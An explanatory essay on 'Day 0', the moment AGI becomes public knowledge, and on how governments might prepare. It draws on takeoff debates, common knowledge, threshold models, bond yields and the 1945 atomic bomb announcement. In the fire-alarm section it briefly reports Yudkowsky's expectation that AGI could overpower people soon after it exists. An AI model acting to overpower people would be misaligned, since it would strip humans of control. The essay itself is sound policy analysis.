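# "Day 0": the public revelation of strong AI as a policy trigger, and how institutions can prepare for it

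## What "Day 0" means

"Day 0" is the moment when the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes public knowledge. AGI means, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Somebody may have built such a system months before Day 0. Day 0 matters to policy because a government that could ignore rumours would probably have to respond once voters and foreign governments knew, using whatever plans it had at the time.

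The term is informal and has no founding text. The economist Tyler Cowen used a similar term, "AGI Day", in the title of his blog post "O3 and AGI, Is April 16th AGI Day?". Third Way, a Washington think tank, cites the post in its explainer on the AI singularity.

Day 0 is easy to confuse with a "zero-day", a software security flaw that the vendor does not yet know about and so has had zero days to fix. Both terms count from when people learn of something, not from when it first exists; a flaw may sit in a program for ten years before anybody finds it. But a zero-day is useful to an attacker for as long as it stays secret, whereas Day 0 is when the public learns that strong AI exists.

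### Four events under one name

Talk of "the day AGI arrives" usually mixes up four events:

1. The system exists.
2. Its makers know what it can do.
3. The public knows. This is Day 0.
4. Authorities act.

They don't have to happen close together or in that order. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 3 March. Here are three hypothetical ways the following months could go.

| Event | A leak | A briefing | A routine release |
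|---|---|---|---|
| The system exists | 3 March | 3 March | 3 March |
| Its makers know | 20 May | 20 May | 9 April |
| The public knows (Day 0) | 2 September | 2 September | 28 March |
| Authorities act | 15 January | 11 June | 30 June |

In the leak scenario, the company's engineers run standard tests all spring but don't realise how capable the model is until 20 May, when somebody gives it a job that would take a person several weeks. They keep quiet, but a newspaper prints the results in September, the company confirms them, and the legislature passes an emergency licensing law the following January. The briefing starts the same way, except that the executives tell the head of government, who puts the company's data centres under military guard almost twelve weeks before the public hears anything. In the routine release, the company sells the model as an ordinary upgrade without noticing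 how capable it is. Customers work out what it can do and post the proof, and the company's staff confirm it twelve days later.

The disclosure gap is the time between a capability existing inside an organisation and the public learning of it. It is six months in the first two cases and 25 days in the routine release. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, puts the real-world gap at typically about three to nine months for a frontier capability, and longer for AGI if the leaders of the AGI project get their way. The essay lists no cases to support this range, so it is best treated as an informed guess. The motives for secrecy are easier to believe. Executives would fear a public backlash and faster competitors, and some would fear that the government might shut them down.

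The same essay predicts something close to the briefing case. The company has a reason to tell the White House early and hardly anyone else, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who already knew would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. The essay concedes that concealment would be hard if the training method needed live interaction with millions of customers. Foreign governments may also find out before the domestic public does. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, kept its secret from Congress better than from the Soviet Union.

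Authorities can act even before AGI exists. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argued that research may reach a point where the remaining steps are clear enough for a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to shorten the work greatly. If states believe the field has reached that point, their incentives to stay open and cooperate may shift suddenly. A government that wrongly believed a rival was one crash programme away from AGI would face the same incentives as one that was right.

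### AGI and "strong AI"

Whether Day 0 has come depends on what counts as AGI, and definitions differ. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wikipedia defines it as AI that would match or surpass people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter on the future of AI that Ajeya Cotra edits, treats these two definitions as similar, though even under them it is debatable whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already qualified. AI Futures Project uses a stricter definition, which requires AI to be at least as good as the best human specialists at every cognitive task.

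An AI system might do the work of a competent accountant or programmer without supervision, and most other paid work too, but be unable to match a top research mathematician. It would arguably count as AGI under OpenAI's definition but not under AI Futures Project's. Two well-informed people could therefore date Day 0 years apart even if they agreed on every test result.

The choice of definition also changes what people want done. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a set of "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation. The players' advice to the US government depended on how much time they thought it had, and their views on that depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected an advantage for whoever reached AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its normal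 procedures.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that no particular level of capability has special significance, so nobody could observe AGI arriving, and that it would have no immediate effect on the world. If they are right, the first row of the table has no date. Day 0 could still happen, because it is an event in public opinion. The public could come, on a particular day, to treat AGI as having arrived, even if engineers could never say which model was the first. But it would then be wrong to say that the public had discovered a fact the company was hiding.

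"Strong AI" has two senses. In policy writing it is a synonym for AGI and describes what a machine can do. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the thesis, which he rejected, that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind and would understand things rather than only simulate understanding. Searle could have accepted that a machine outperformed every accountant and still denied that it understood accounting. A finance ministry would have to respond to that machine whether or not it had a mind, so Day 0 concerns strong AI only in the policy sense.

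### Common knowledge

A company could publish decisive test results on page 140 of a technical report, and thousands of specialists could read them, without Day 0 having happened. The results would be public but not common knowledge, which in game theory means that everyone in a group knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The later steps change what people do. The usual illustration is a puzzle about two children, Anna and Beth, who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father says, in front of both, that at least one of them is muddy. He then asks any child who knows that she is muddy to step forward, and after a pause he asks again. Neither moves at the first request, but both step forward at the second.

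Each child could already see a muddy face, so the father told them nothing new about the mud. But before he spoke, Anna could not be sure that Beth knew there was any mud, because if Anna's forehead were clean, Beth would be looking at a clean face. After he spoke, Anna could reason that if her own forehead were clean, Beth would have realized at once that she was the muddy one and stepped forward. Beth stayed put, so Anna had to be muddy. Beth could reason the same way about Anna. If the father had whispered the same sentence to each child separately, neither would have stepped forward.

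Politicians can find themselves in a similar position. Take a legislator who privately believes that AGI exists and would like an emergency bill, but who will look foolish if she sponsors one and her colleagues call it science fiction. Say she values success at 1 and puts the cost of a lonely failure at 3. If *q* is the probability, in her judgement, that enough colleagues will join her, then sponsoring the bill is worthwhile when

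*q* × 1 − (1 − *q*) × 3 > 0, that is, when *q* > 3/4.

A confidential briefing can make her certain about the AI but barely change *q*, because she can't tell who else was briefed or who believed it. *q* can change a lot after a press conference that the whole chamber watches, even if every member had the same briefing a month earlier. The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on her colleagues wanting roughly the bill she wants. If they don't, the press conference will only make their disagreement obvious.

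### Policy windows and focusing events

Political scientists have studied for four decades when attention turns into law. The best-known answer is the multiple streams framework, which John Kingdon set out in 1984, building on an older "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes that older model as one in which problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision often exist independently and combine unpredictably.

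Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for policymakers' attention, which they notice through statistics, feedback on existing programmes or striking events. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists may have been refining for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of the party balance in government, the preferences of interest groups and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When a problem, a ready proposal and political will come together, they open a policy window, which is a short period in which change can pass.

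Day 0 would give the problem stream a sudden, strong push and would probably shift the national mood, but it would not add to the supply of proposals. A workable law on emergency powers over data centres, for example, takes months to draft, so a ministry that starts drafting on Day 0 may finish after attention has moved elsewhere.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a shock that draws attention to a problem, but he defined it loosely. Birkland defined it more precisely in *After Disaster*, a study of the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his full definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Policymakers and the public learn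 of it at virtually the same time. Birkland included the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

Day 0 only partly meets this definition. It would be rare, and a system able to replace most office workers would reveal plenty of possible harm. But the harm would be spread across whole economies, and in the briefing case the head of government finds out months before the public.

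DeLeo and his colleagues, including Birkland, found that COVID-19 did not meet Birkland's definition either, because it was not sudden, experts had expected something like it, and it struck everywhere. Yet when they compared case numbers with mentions in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times*, they found that the pandemic had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press. A revelation of AGI could likewise fall outside the definition and still dominate politics for a time. As of early 2021, DeLeo and his colleagues had not found robust learning that governments could apply to similar future hazards.

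Focusing events often put an issue on the agenda without changing the law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of these events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that interest groups often work to expand or contain the issue afterwards. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings, which capture the agenda but do not often lead to policy change, because advocates on each side of this bitterly contested subject flood the debate with their own account of the problem. In other cases, interest fades as people see what a solution would cost, a cycle that Anthony Downs described in 1972. Even a new law may do little more than give existing institutions more money.

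Other shocks have changed policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security worldwide. The deadlock implies that legislators already had proposals, which fits Kingdon's account. AI policy has proposals too, but well-funded groups disagree about what the problem is, so Day 0 might lead to little policy change, as the school shootings did. DeLeo and colleagues add that policy windows tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, rather than after a single event. Earlier "warning shots", AI incidents that alarm people but leave them able to respond, could therefore matter as much as Day 0.

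Governments can also try to decide on their response before the window opens. A policy trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts an agreed action when it is met, so that people can debate what to do while there is still time. AI companies have used a version of this. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its counterparts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie stricter safeguards to specific dangerous capabilities, without reference to a threshold of general intelligence. The reasoning is that a system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology well before it met anyone's definition of AGI.

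Day 0 is an awkward policy trigger. A law that takes effect when AGI exists needs a definition that the parties will still accept when that day comes. If it instead took effect when the public believed AGI existed, a hoax could trigger it, as could a chief executive's claims to attract investors. Tying the law to what AI developers know avoids both problems, but someone then has to require them to disclose it.

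## Whether the moment would be sharp or gradual

The pace of AI progress doesn't determine whether the public will recognize strong AI suddenly or gradually. Day 0 could come suddenly even if AI improves steadily, and the public might take years to accept a sudden breakthrough.

Suppose a company's best model can do jobs that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every three months without any breakthrough. If the company releases a new model every month, each one handles jobs about 26% longer than the last, and customers may never notice a turning point. If it releases nothing for a year, the public goes from one-hour jobs to sixteen-hour jobs in a single release, even though the company's engineers see the same steady progress as they would with monthly releases.

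Researchers use "takeoff" for AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, notes that even a fast takeoff could be continuous. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared this to Mount Everest, which is dangerously steep even though each millimetre of the slope is close in height to the next. He was describing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within another year, so the whole transition might fit within one parliamentary term.

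### The case for a gradual arrival

According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries and fast if it lasted minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that takeoff would be slow, but he meant something much quicker than Bostrom did. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubled over some complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. At 3% annual growth, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times that rate.

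He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse version of any incredibly intelligent AI first. That version would change the world almost as much, including its effects on growth and military power. By the time the most powerful systems arrive, strange things will have been happening for years and people will already be alarmed. On this account, the public would not learn about strong AI on a single day.

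Human evolution looks like a counterexample, since chimpanzees have most of our brain machinery and almost none of our influence. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology, whereas engineers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should grow more smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected this in a published set of comments and conversations (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that precursors nearly always exist but denied that they have a proportionate effect. He said the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just slightly slower aircraft. He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value.

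Yudkowsky's examples show that a precursor can be nearly complete and nearly useless. But language models have been useful at many intermediate levels. In June 2025, Sam Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT, which fell well short of the stricter definitions of AGI. That is closer to what Christiano expected than to a world where people see nothing until the end. It doesn't show that the last steps will be as smooth as the early ones.

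The history of technology also offers some support for expecting gradual progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. Large jumps are extremely rare across technologies, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AGI is more likely than other technologies to bring one, though it regards the question as open.

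Narayanan and Kapoor give a different argument for a gradual arrival. In "AGI is not a milestone" (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025), they argue that even a sudden jump in capability would change the economy slowly, because people would still have to turn the model into products, train staff, reorganise firms and rewrite laws. Electricity, computing and the internet all took decades to spread. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and it was remarkable mainly for how long it lasted.

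They also stress that AI's abilities are uneven. A system can be superhuman at many tasks but lack a toddler's understanding of the world in others. So it might overtake the typical professional in translation one year, in tax advice three years later and in running a warehouse some time after that. A translator and a warehouse manager would then have good reasons to date AGI differently. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this unevenness explains why some commentators called OpenAI's o3 AGI in April 2025 while others, judging it by different kinds of work, thought it a marginal improvement.

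Altman also expects a gradual arrival but thinks the change will be enormous and much faster. In his essay he described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, because people soon take each new wonder for granted. AI Magazine (2025) quotes him as saying that the year someone declares AGI matters much less than the steady exponential. He runs OpenAI, which would suffer if governments panicked, so his reassurance should carry somewhat less weight. But his essay was a small test of whether an announcement can create common knowledge. It declared that the takeoff had started, and this did not become common knowledge even though he heads a leading AI company. According to Fortune (2025), the result was a heated debate on social media.

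Governments would have a few years to adapt if Altman and Christiano are right, and decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are. A finance ministry that heard only that the arrival would be "gradual" wouldn't know whether to rewrite the tax code this year or commission a study.

### The case for a sharp arrival

A smooth trend can still produce an abrupt change if AI starts doing the research that improves AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) estimated that the number of AI systems doing research could grow about 25-fold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5%. They multiplied the growth in computing power available to run models, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth in how many copies of a model of given ability each unit of computing power could run, about tenfold a year.

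If human research effort stays constant at 1 and the AI contribution grows 25-fold each year, the AI contribution is 1/625 (less than 0.2%) of human effort two years before matching it, 4% one year before, and 25 times human effort one year after. A government that watched only the total would see almost no change until the final year before AI matches human effort, even though the AI growth rate is constant. National accounts could be misleading in the same way. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, describes an economy in which the AI-driven part grows for years but is too small to move GDP until it has nearly reached the transformative level.

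This calculation assumes that the trends of early 2025 continue until AI matches human researchers, and it measures research effort, which may not turn into discoveries at the same rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower gains in fields that depend on long or expensive experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI research also has bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. But they concede that they could be wrong about self-improving AI and that it might have some sudden effects, so they support early warning systems for it. These systems would have to monitor the pace of AI research directly, because AI could meet a definition of AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

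Secrecy could turn smooth progress into a public shock even if AI did not speed up AI research, and the shock would be larger if it did. AI Futures Project guesses that the typical disclosure gap is three to nine months. A gap that long is tolerable when a model improves modestly in that time, but if AI research effort were growing 25-fold a year, it would increase elevenfold in nine months.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anybody can keep such secrets, because hundreds of thousands of people have the relevant skills and they work for private firms. This is a good argument that no country could hold a monopoly for years, but a weaker one that no company could hide a single result for a few months, because far fewer people would have to stay silent. Competition limits the shock more reliably. If a rival is three months behind, the public will soon see something similar whether or not the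 first company discloses its result.

The remaining route is a demonstration that nobody can dismiss. The usual comparison is with a nuclear explosion, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject it because they don't think anybody could observe AGI arriving. Yudkowsky instead compares it to the attacks of September 11, 2001, when the public response was sudden whatever the underlying trend. He allows that there might have been a smaller precedent, such as a light aircraft hitting a building, but says that no front page a year earlier was a tenth as alarming.

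An AI disaster could have the same effect, but it would show that AI is dangerous, not that it is generally intelligent, since a system far short of AGI could cause one. Feats that would be better evidence of general intelligence have been easier to dismiss. People once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent. AI has since managed them all, as *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* recounts, and most people did not conclude that AGI was near.

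### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky had predicted this pattern in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five out of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. Students on their own reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students placed with two actors who pretended not to care.

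Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people looking calm. A fire alarm gets people to leave because it creates common knowledge that it is time to go, so nobody looks foolish for going. It has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire.

He argued that AGI will never have such an alarm. There may be plenty of signs, but they will always be open to dispute. One reason is a selection effect. People are unsure which tasks need real intelligence, so the first impressive task a machine masters will tend to be one that is easier than they thought. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Garry Kasparov showed in part that chess was easier than people had thought.

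Another reason is that a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, while everyone else judges from average knowledge. Even the best-informed can be wrong until shortly before it happens. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. The public can't rely on an expert consensus either. Yudkowsky cites a survey, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, that asked 352 researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people. They said 44 years when asked about every "task" but 121 years when asked about every "occupation".

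Yudkowsky expected no alarm "that is not an actual running AGI". That claim is about warnings before AGI, so it is compatible with Day 0, when the public would learn of a running AGI. He thinks this would probably be too late, because he expects AGI to be able to overpower people soon after it exists. Somebody who thinks AGI would be manageable for a few years can accept his argument about warnings and still think Day 0 worth preparing for. But the selection effect might continue after AGI arrives. If people can explain away each impressive result before AGI, they can probably explain away a few more afterwards, and Day 0 would come late or never.

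Grace (2021) replied that Yudkowsky had misunderstood fire alarms. In one experiment she discusses in *Beyond fire alarms*, participants kept filling in questionnaires while an alarm rang, often because they assumed somebody would lead them out if it mattered. So an alarm does not reliably create common knowledge that it is time to leave. Grace thinks it works in more modest ways, for instance by giving a nervous person an excuse to go without admitting to fear. These effects come in degrees, and a report or a respected scientist's warning can have some of them. She also points to risks such as climate change and the hole in the ozone layer, which people took seriously without a single moment when worry became acceptable. She agrees that people tend to be less cautious in company, but doubts that fear of embarrassment is the whole reason. She concludes that the lack of a fire alarm for AI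 matters less than Yudkowsky thought.

Her examples are good evidence that societies can act without an alarm. They are less reassuring about timing, because both problems gave governments years or decades for concern to build. If AI went from doing a fifth of human work to all of it in three years, concern that grew at the pace of climate politics would come after the change was complete. People install real fire alarms and hold drills so that everyone knows what the noise means. A government could do something similar for AI if it chose the signal in advance.

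### Thresholds

The students in the smoke-filled room were each waiting for somebody else to move. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what can happen in larger groups. He imagined 100 people in a square, any of whom might join a riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before they join.

Suppose the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. That brings in the person with threshold 1, and the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

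If somebody whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the person whose threshold is 0 still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. The average threshold has risen from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of rioters has fallen from 100 to 1.

More generally, let *F*(*k*) be the number of people whose threshold is *k* or lower. If *k* people are acting, the crowd grows as long as *F*(*k*) is greater than *k*, and it stops when

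*F*(*k*) = *k*.

In the first crowd, *F*(*k*) = *k* + 1 for every *k* up to 99, so it grows until everybody has joined. In the second crowd, *F*(1) = 1, so it stops at one person.

The same reasoning applies to Day 0 if rioting is replaced with publicly treating AGI as having arrived, and if we assume that better AI lowers people's thresholds. In the second crowd, one enthusiast has been claiming alone that AGI is here. If a slightly better AI model lowers the threshold of one of the two people at 2 to 1, all 100 people end up making the claim. But if a far better model instead takes ten off every threshold above 50, nobody joins the enthusiast, because those people are still waiting for dozens of others.

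Gradual progress in AI can therefore produce sudden recognition, gradual recognition, or none. Recognition is gradual if people judge the evidence for themselves and pay little attention to one another. Public reaction, whether outcry or calm, is thus weak evidence about whether AI has made a sudden or important advance. A ministry that tracked AI test scores perfectly could still be badly wrong about when Day 0 would come.

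The model leaves out a good deal. In it, everyone in the square can see everyone else, whereas people mostly see their friends, their colleagues and whatever the news covers. Each rioter counts the same, though a head of government who said that AGI existed would move far more people than an anonymous engineer. Nobody in the model changes their mind and goes home, and nobody tries to start or stop the cascade, though AI companies, their investors and their critics would all have reasons to try. People in the model also react only to what others have already done, whereas the legislator in the earlier example would act on what she expected her colleagues to do. Finally, the model would produce the same cascade even if the enthusiast were mistaken.

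### What bond markets did

Investors' beliefs about AI affect market prices, so daily price changes can help reveal how those beliefs shift. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines how US bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024.

Bonds are informative because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. In a standard simplified model,

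*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. If *γ* is 2, expecting one percentage point more growth a year raises the interest rate by two points. Fear of extinction also raises it, since there is little point in saving for a future that you may not see. Greater uncertainty about growth works the other way, because people save more as a precaution.

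Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term yields usually fell after releases, whereas they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that a transformation was closer. The mean and median responses were both negative, and yields on long-term Treasury bonds, inflation-protected Treasuries and corporate bonds stayed lower for weeks. The falls were statistically and economically significant, and were concentrated in bonds with longer maturities. Under their model, a fuller version of the equation above, the falls mean that investors expected less growth, or thought extreme outcomes such as human extinction or an economy with no scarcity were less likely, or both. Changes in uncertainty about growth did not seem to explain the result.

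If the releases caused these movements, they gave new information even to professional investors, who had strong incentives to find out beforehand. That is evidence against the idea that the informed public learns about AI steadily, a little at a time. Investors seem to have learned that the models were less transformative than they had hoped or feared, although yields alone can't show whether it was their hopes or their fears that fell.

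A few coincidences could have a large effect on the average, because only a limited number of major releases took place in those two years and bond yields over several weeks also respond to inflation figures, central bank decisions and much else. Companies also choose their release dates, and rumours often come first, so the movement around a release reflects only what investors had not already guessed. A study that found no movement would therefore not have shown that a model was unimportant.

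Investors are also a small and unusual part of the public. They can profit from a correct belief about AI even if everyone else thinks it's absurd, so they don't share legislators' fear of acting alone. A large move in bond yields could show that investors had recognised AGI well before most voters or politicians did.

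## The atomic bomb, August 1945

The atomic bomb is the clearest case of a government revealing a secret and decisive technology on a single day. At 11 a.m. Washington time on 6 August 1945, the White House gave reporters a statement in President Harry Truman's name, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman Reports, “It is an Atomic Bomb”*. It announced that an American aircraft had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima sixteen hours earlier. Few Americans had heard of the Manhattan Project, though it employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares it in size to the American car industry.

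The disclosure gap was only 21 days if counted from 16 July, when the project's scientists tested the first atomic device ("Trinity") in the New Mexico desert. But the people in charge had expected the bomb to work and had been preparing for its announcement since early 1944.

### Preparing for the "Interim"

They worried about the period between the first use of the bomb and the arrival of laws and international agreements to govern it, which they called the "Interim". As the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts in *The Smyth Report* (2017), they drafted legislation, considered schemes for international control and spent a lot of time on publicity. They also made plans in case the war ended before they used the bomb.

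In September 1944 two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, sent the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, a memorandum on the limits of secrecy, the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified documents, notes that some historians think President Roosevelt's belief that the United States and Britain could keep an atomic monopoly after the war prompted the memorandum.

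Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb thirteen days into his presidency. Stimson warned him that the American monopoly would almost certainly not last. One of the two papers for the meeting ran to 23 pages, and Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers. The meeting took no more than 45 minutes, and Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anybody could have absorbed so much new material in that time.

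In May, Stimson set up the Interim Committee with Truman's approval. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Interim Committee* (2014), it met eight times and covered wartime controls, publicity, post-war research and legislation. Nearly all its members were civilians, including Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, who represented Truman. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, later said that the committee existed less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone to use the bomb. If so, the committee was partly meant to make the decision look legitimate once the public learned of it.

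### The Franck Report

Some of the project's scientists thought the government was about to reveal the bomb in the wrong way. On 11 June, seven of them at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago made their case in the *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report after the committee's chairman, the physicist James Franck.

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because scientists in other countries already knew the underlying facts. Without effective international control, other countries would start building bombs as soon as they learned of the American one, and the United States would be at a disadvantage in a race against countries whose people and industry were more spread out. The safety of the United States would therefore depend on an international agreement,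 which a surprise attack on Japan would make harder to get. The report recommended that the government reveal the bomb by exploding one in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Interim Committee's Science Panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied on 16 June that it could think of no technical demonstration likely to end the war. But it wanted the government to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to ask how they might cooperate (Science Panel, 1945). On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to bomb a war plant without warning, and also recommended that Truman tell Stalin about the bomb at the Potsdam conference.

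Both sides cared about what the rest of the world would conclude. The group that chose targets wanted the first use to be "sufficiently spectacular for the importance of the weapon to be internationally recognized". Franck's committee wanted other governments to see American restraint as well as American power. Nobody can know whether a demonstration would have made an agreement easier. By the committee's reasoning, a demonstration alone would not have prevented an arms race, which it expected to begin by the next morning unless there was international control.

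In early June, Truman and Stimson agreed that Truman would stall if anybody asked about atomic weapons at his July conference with Stalin. They hoped to trade technical information for Soviet concessions later, as Atomic Archive describes. Truman only hinted at the bomb when he met Stalin, but Soviet spies inside the project had already reported on it, so he and Stimson had less secret information to trade than they thought.

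### The public explanation

William Laurence of the *New York Times* wrote the first version of the release that reporters received on 6 August. He could not make it sound like a president, so Arthur Page, a vice president of AT&T and a friend of Stimson's, took over. *Editing Truman's Announcement of the Bomb (1945)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes four pages of comments on Page's draft by an Army lawyer, William Consodine. The plan was to publish a longer statement by Stimson about twelve hours after Truman's. Consodine objected that reporters would speculate in the meantime, and officials later agreed to issue the second statement immediately after the first.

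One draft of the announcement, *President Truman's Press Conference Speech* (1945), has a blank for the name of the city. On 30 July Stimson cabled Truman in Potsdam for permission to release the final text. Truman wrote his approval on the back of the message, on the condition that the text not come out before 2 August. People sometimes mistake this note for his order to drop the bomb (*Release When Ready*, Prologue Magazine, 2005).

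Truman promised to ask Congress for a commission to control atomic power and said the production methods would stay secret for the time being. In *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson*, Stimson (1945) described the factories, named the contractors and disclosed that the project had received $1.95 billion by the end of June. He admitted that Congress had been unable to keep a close check on the money. He also revealed the Interim Committee, so the public learned about the bomb and the body planning for its control on the same day.

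Six days later the War Department published a technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Bush and Conant had wanted the Smyth Report because they thought citizens needed to know the basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. Groves feared that the roughly half a million people who had worked on the project would gradually leak its secrets unless someone told them what they could discuss. They were now free to discuss anything in the report, but could be prosecuted under the Espionage Act for revealing more. The report's security rules allowed only material that was already known, fairly obvious or of no real use in making a bomb. Truman himself made the final decision to publish, despite British reluctance and arguments from others that the report would help the Soviet Union.

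This was the most successful of the preparations. The government gave the public a detailed account within a week and withheld the secrets it most wanted to protect. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz, whose work Wellerstein discusses, argues that the Smyth Report also shaped later histories, which inherited its emphasis on physicists over the chemists and engineers, whose work was harder to declassify.

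But the explanation was wrong in places. Truman's statement put the power of the Hiroshima bomb at more than 20,000 tons of TNT, when it was nearer 13,000 to 16,000. More seriously, the project's leaders had assumed that the blast and fire would kill anybody who received a dangerous dose of radiation, so Japanese reports of casualties from radiation sickness took them by surprise. Groves tried hard to deny or suppress the reports. The planners were less honest about radiation sickness than about the questions they had prepared for.

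### The first bill

The Interim Committee also had a draft law before Hiroshima. On 19 July, three days after the Trinity test, four of its members reviewed a bill by two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury. The bill would have created a nine-member commission with two seats each for Army and Navy officers. According to the Interim Committee's minutes (1945), Bush and Conant wanted only civilians on the commission. Conant also disliked its sweeping powers over university research, and Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad. Royall replied that Congress would probably act faster if the commission had strong military representation.

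Truman called for quick passage of the resulting May–Johnson bill on 3 October, 58 days after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant testified for it alongside Groves, despite their earlier doubts. But many of the project's scientists in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the uranium production site in Tennessee, opposed it. They thought it would keep research under military control, and they wanted to exchange scientific information freely again now that the war was over. The bill also included prison terms of up to ten years for breaches of secrecy (Garisto, 2021, *December 1945*).

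The scientists had become famous almost overnight, which must have helped them get a hearing. Consodine had complained in June that the draft announcements gave them far too much credit. The Army then published a history of the project that presented physicists as its heroes, which probably strengthened the opponents of the Army's own bill.

Truman withdrew his support for the first bill as opposition grew. Senator Brien McMahon held hearings and introduced a substitute bill on 20 December, which Groves opposed because he thought it was weak on security and gave the military too small a role. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. Royall had expected the military seats in the first bill to speed its passage, but The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes its failure to the belief that it gave the military too much power.

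Bush and Conant had raised much the same objections in private, so the Interim Committee had some warning. But because it worked in secret, it could not find out how strongly hundreds of other scientists felt, or how Congress would react once those scientists spoke up. Any group that drafts a law in secret will have this problem.

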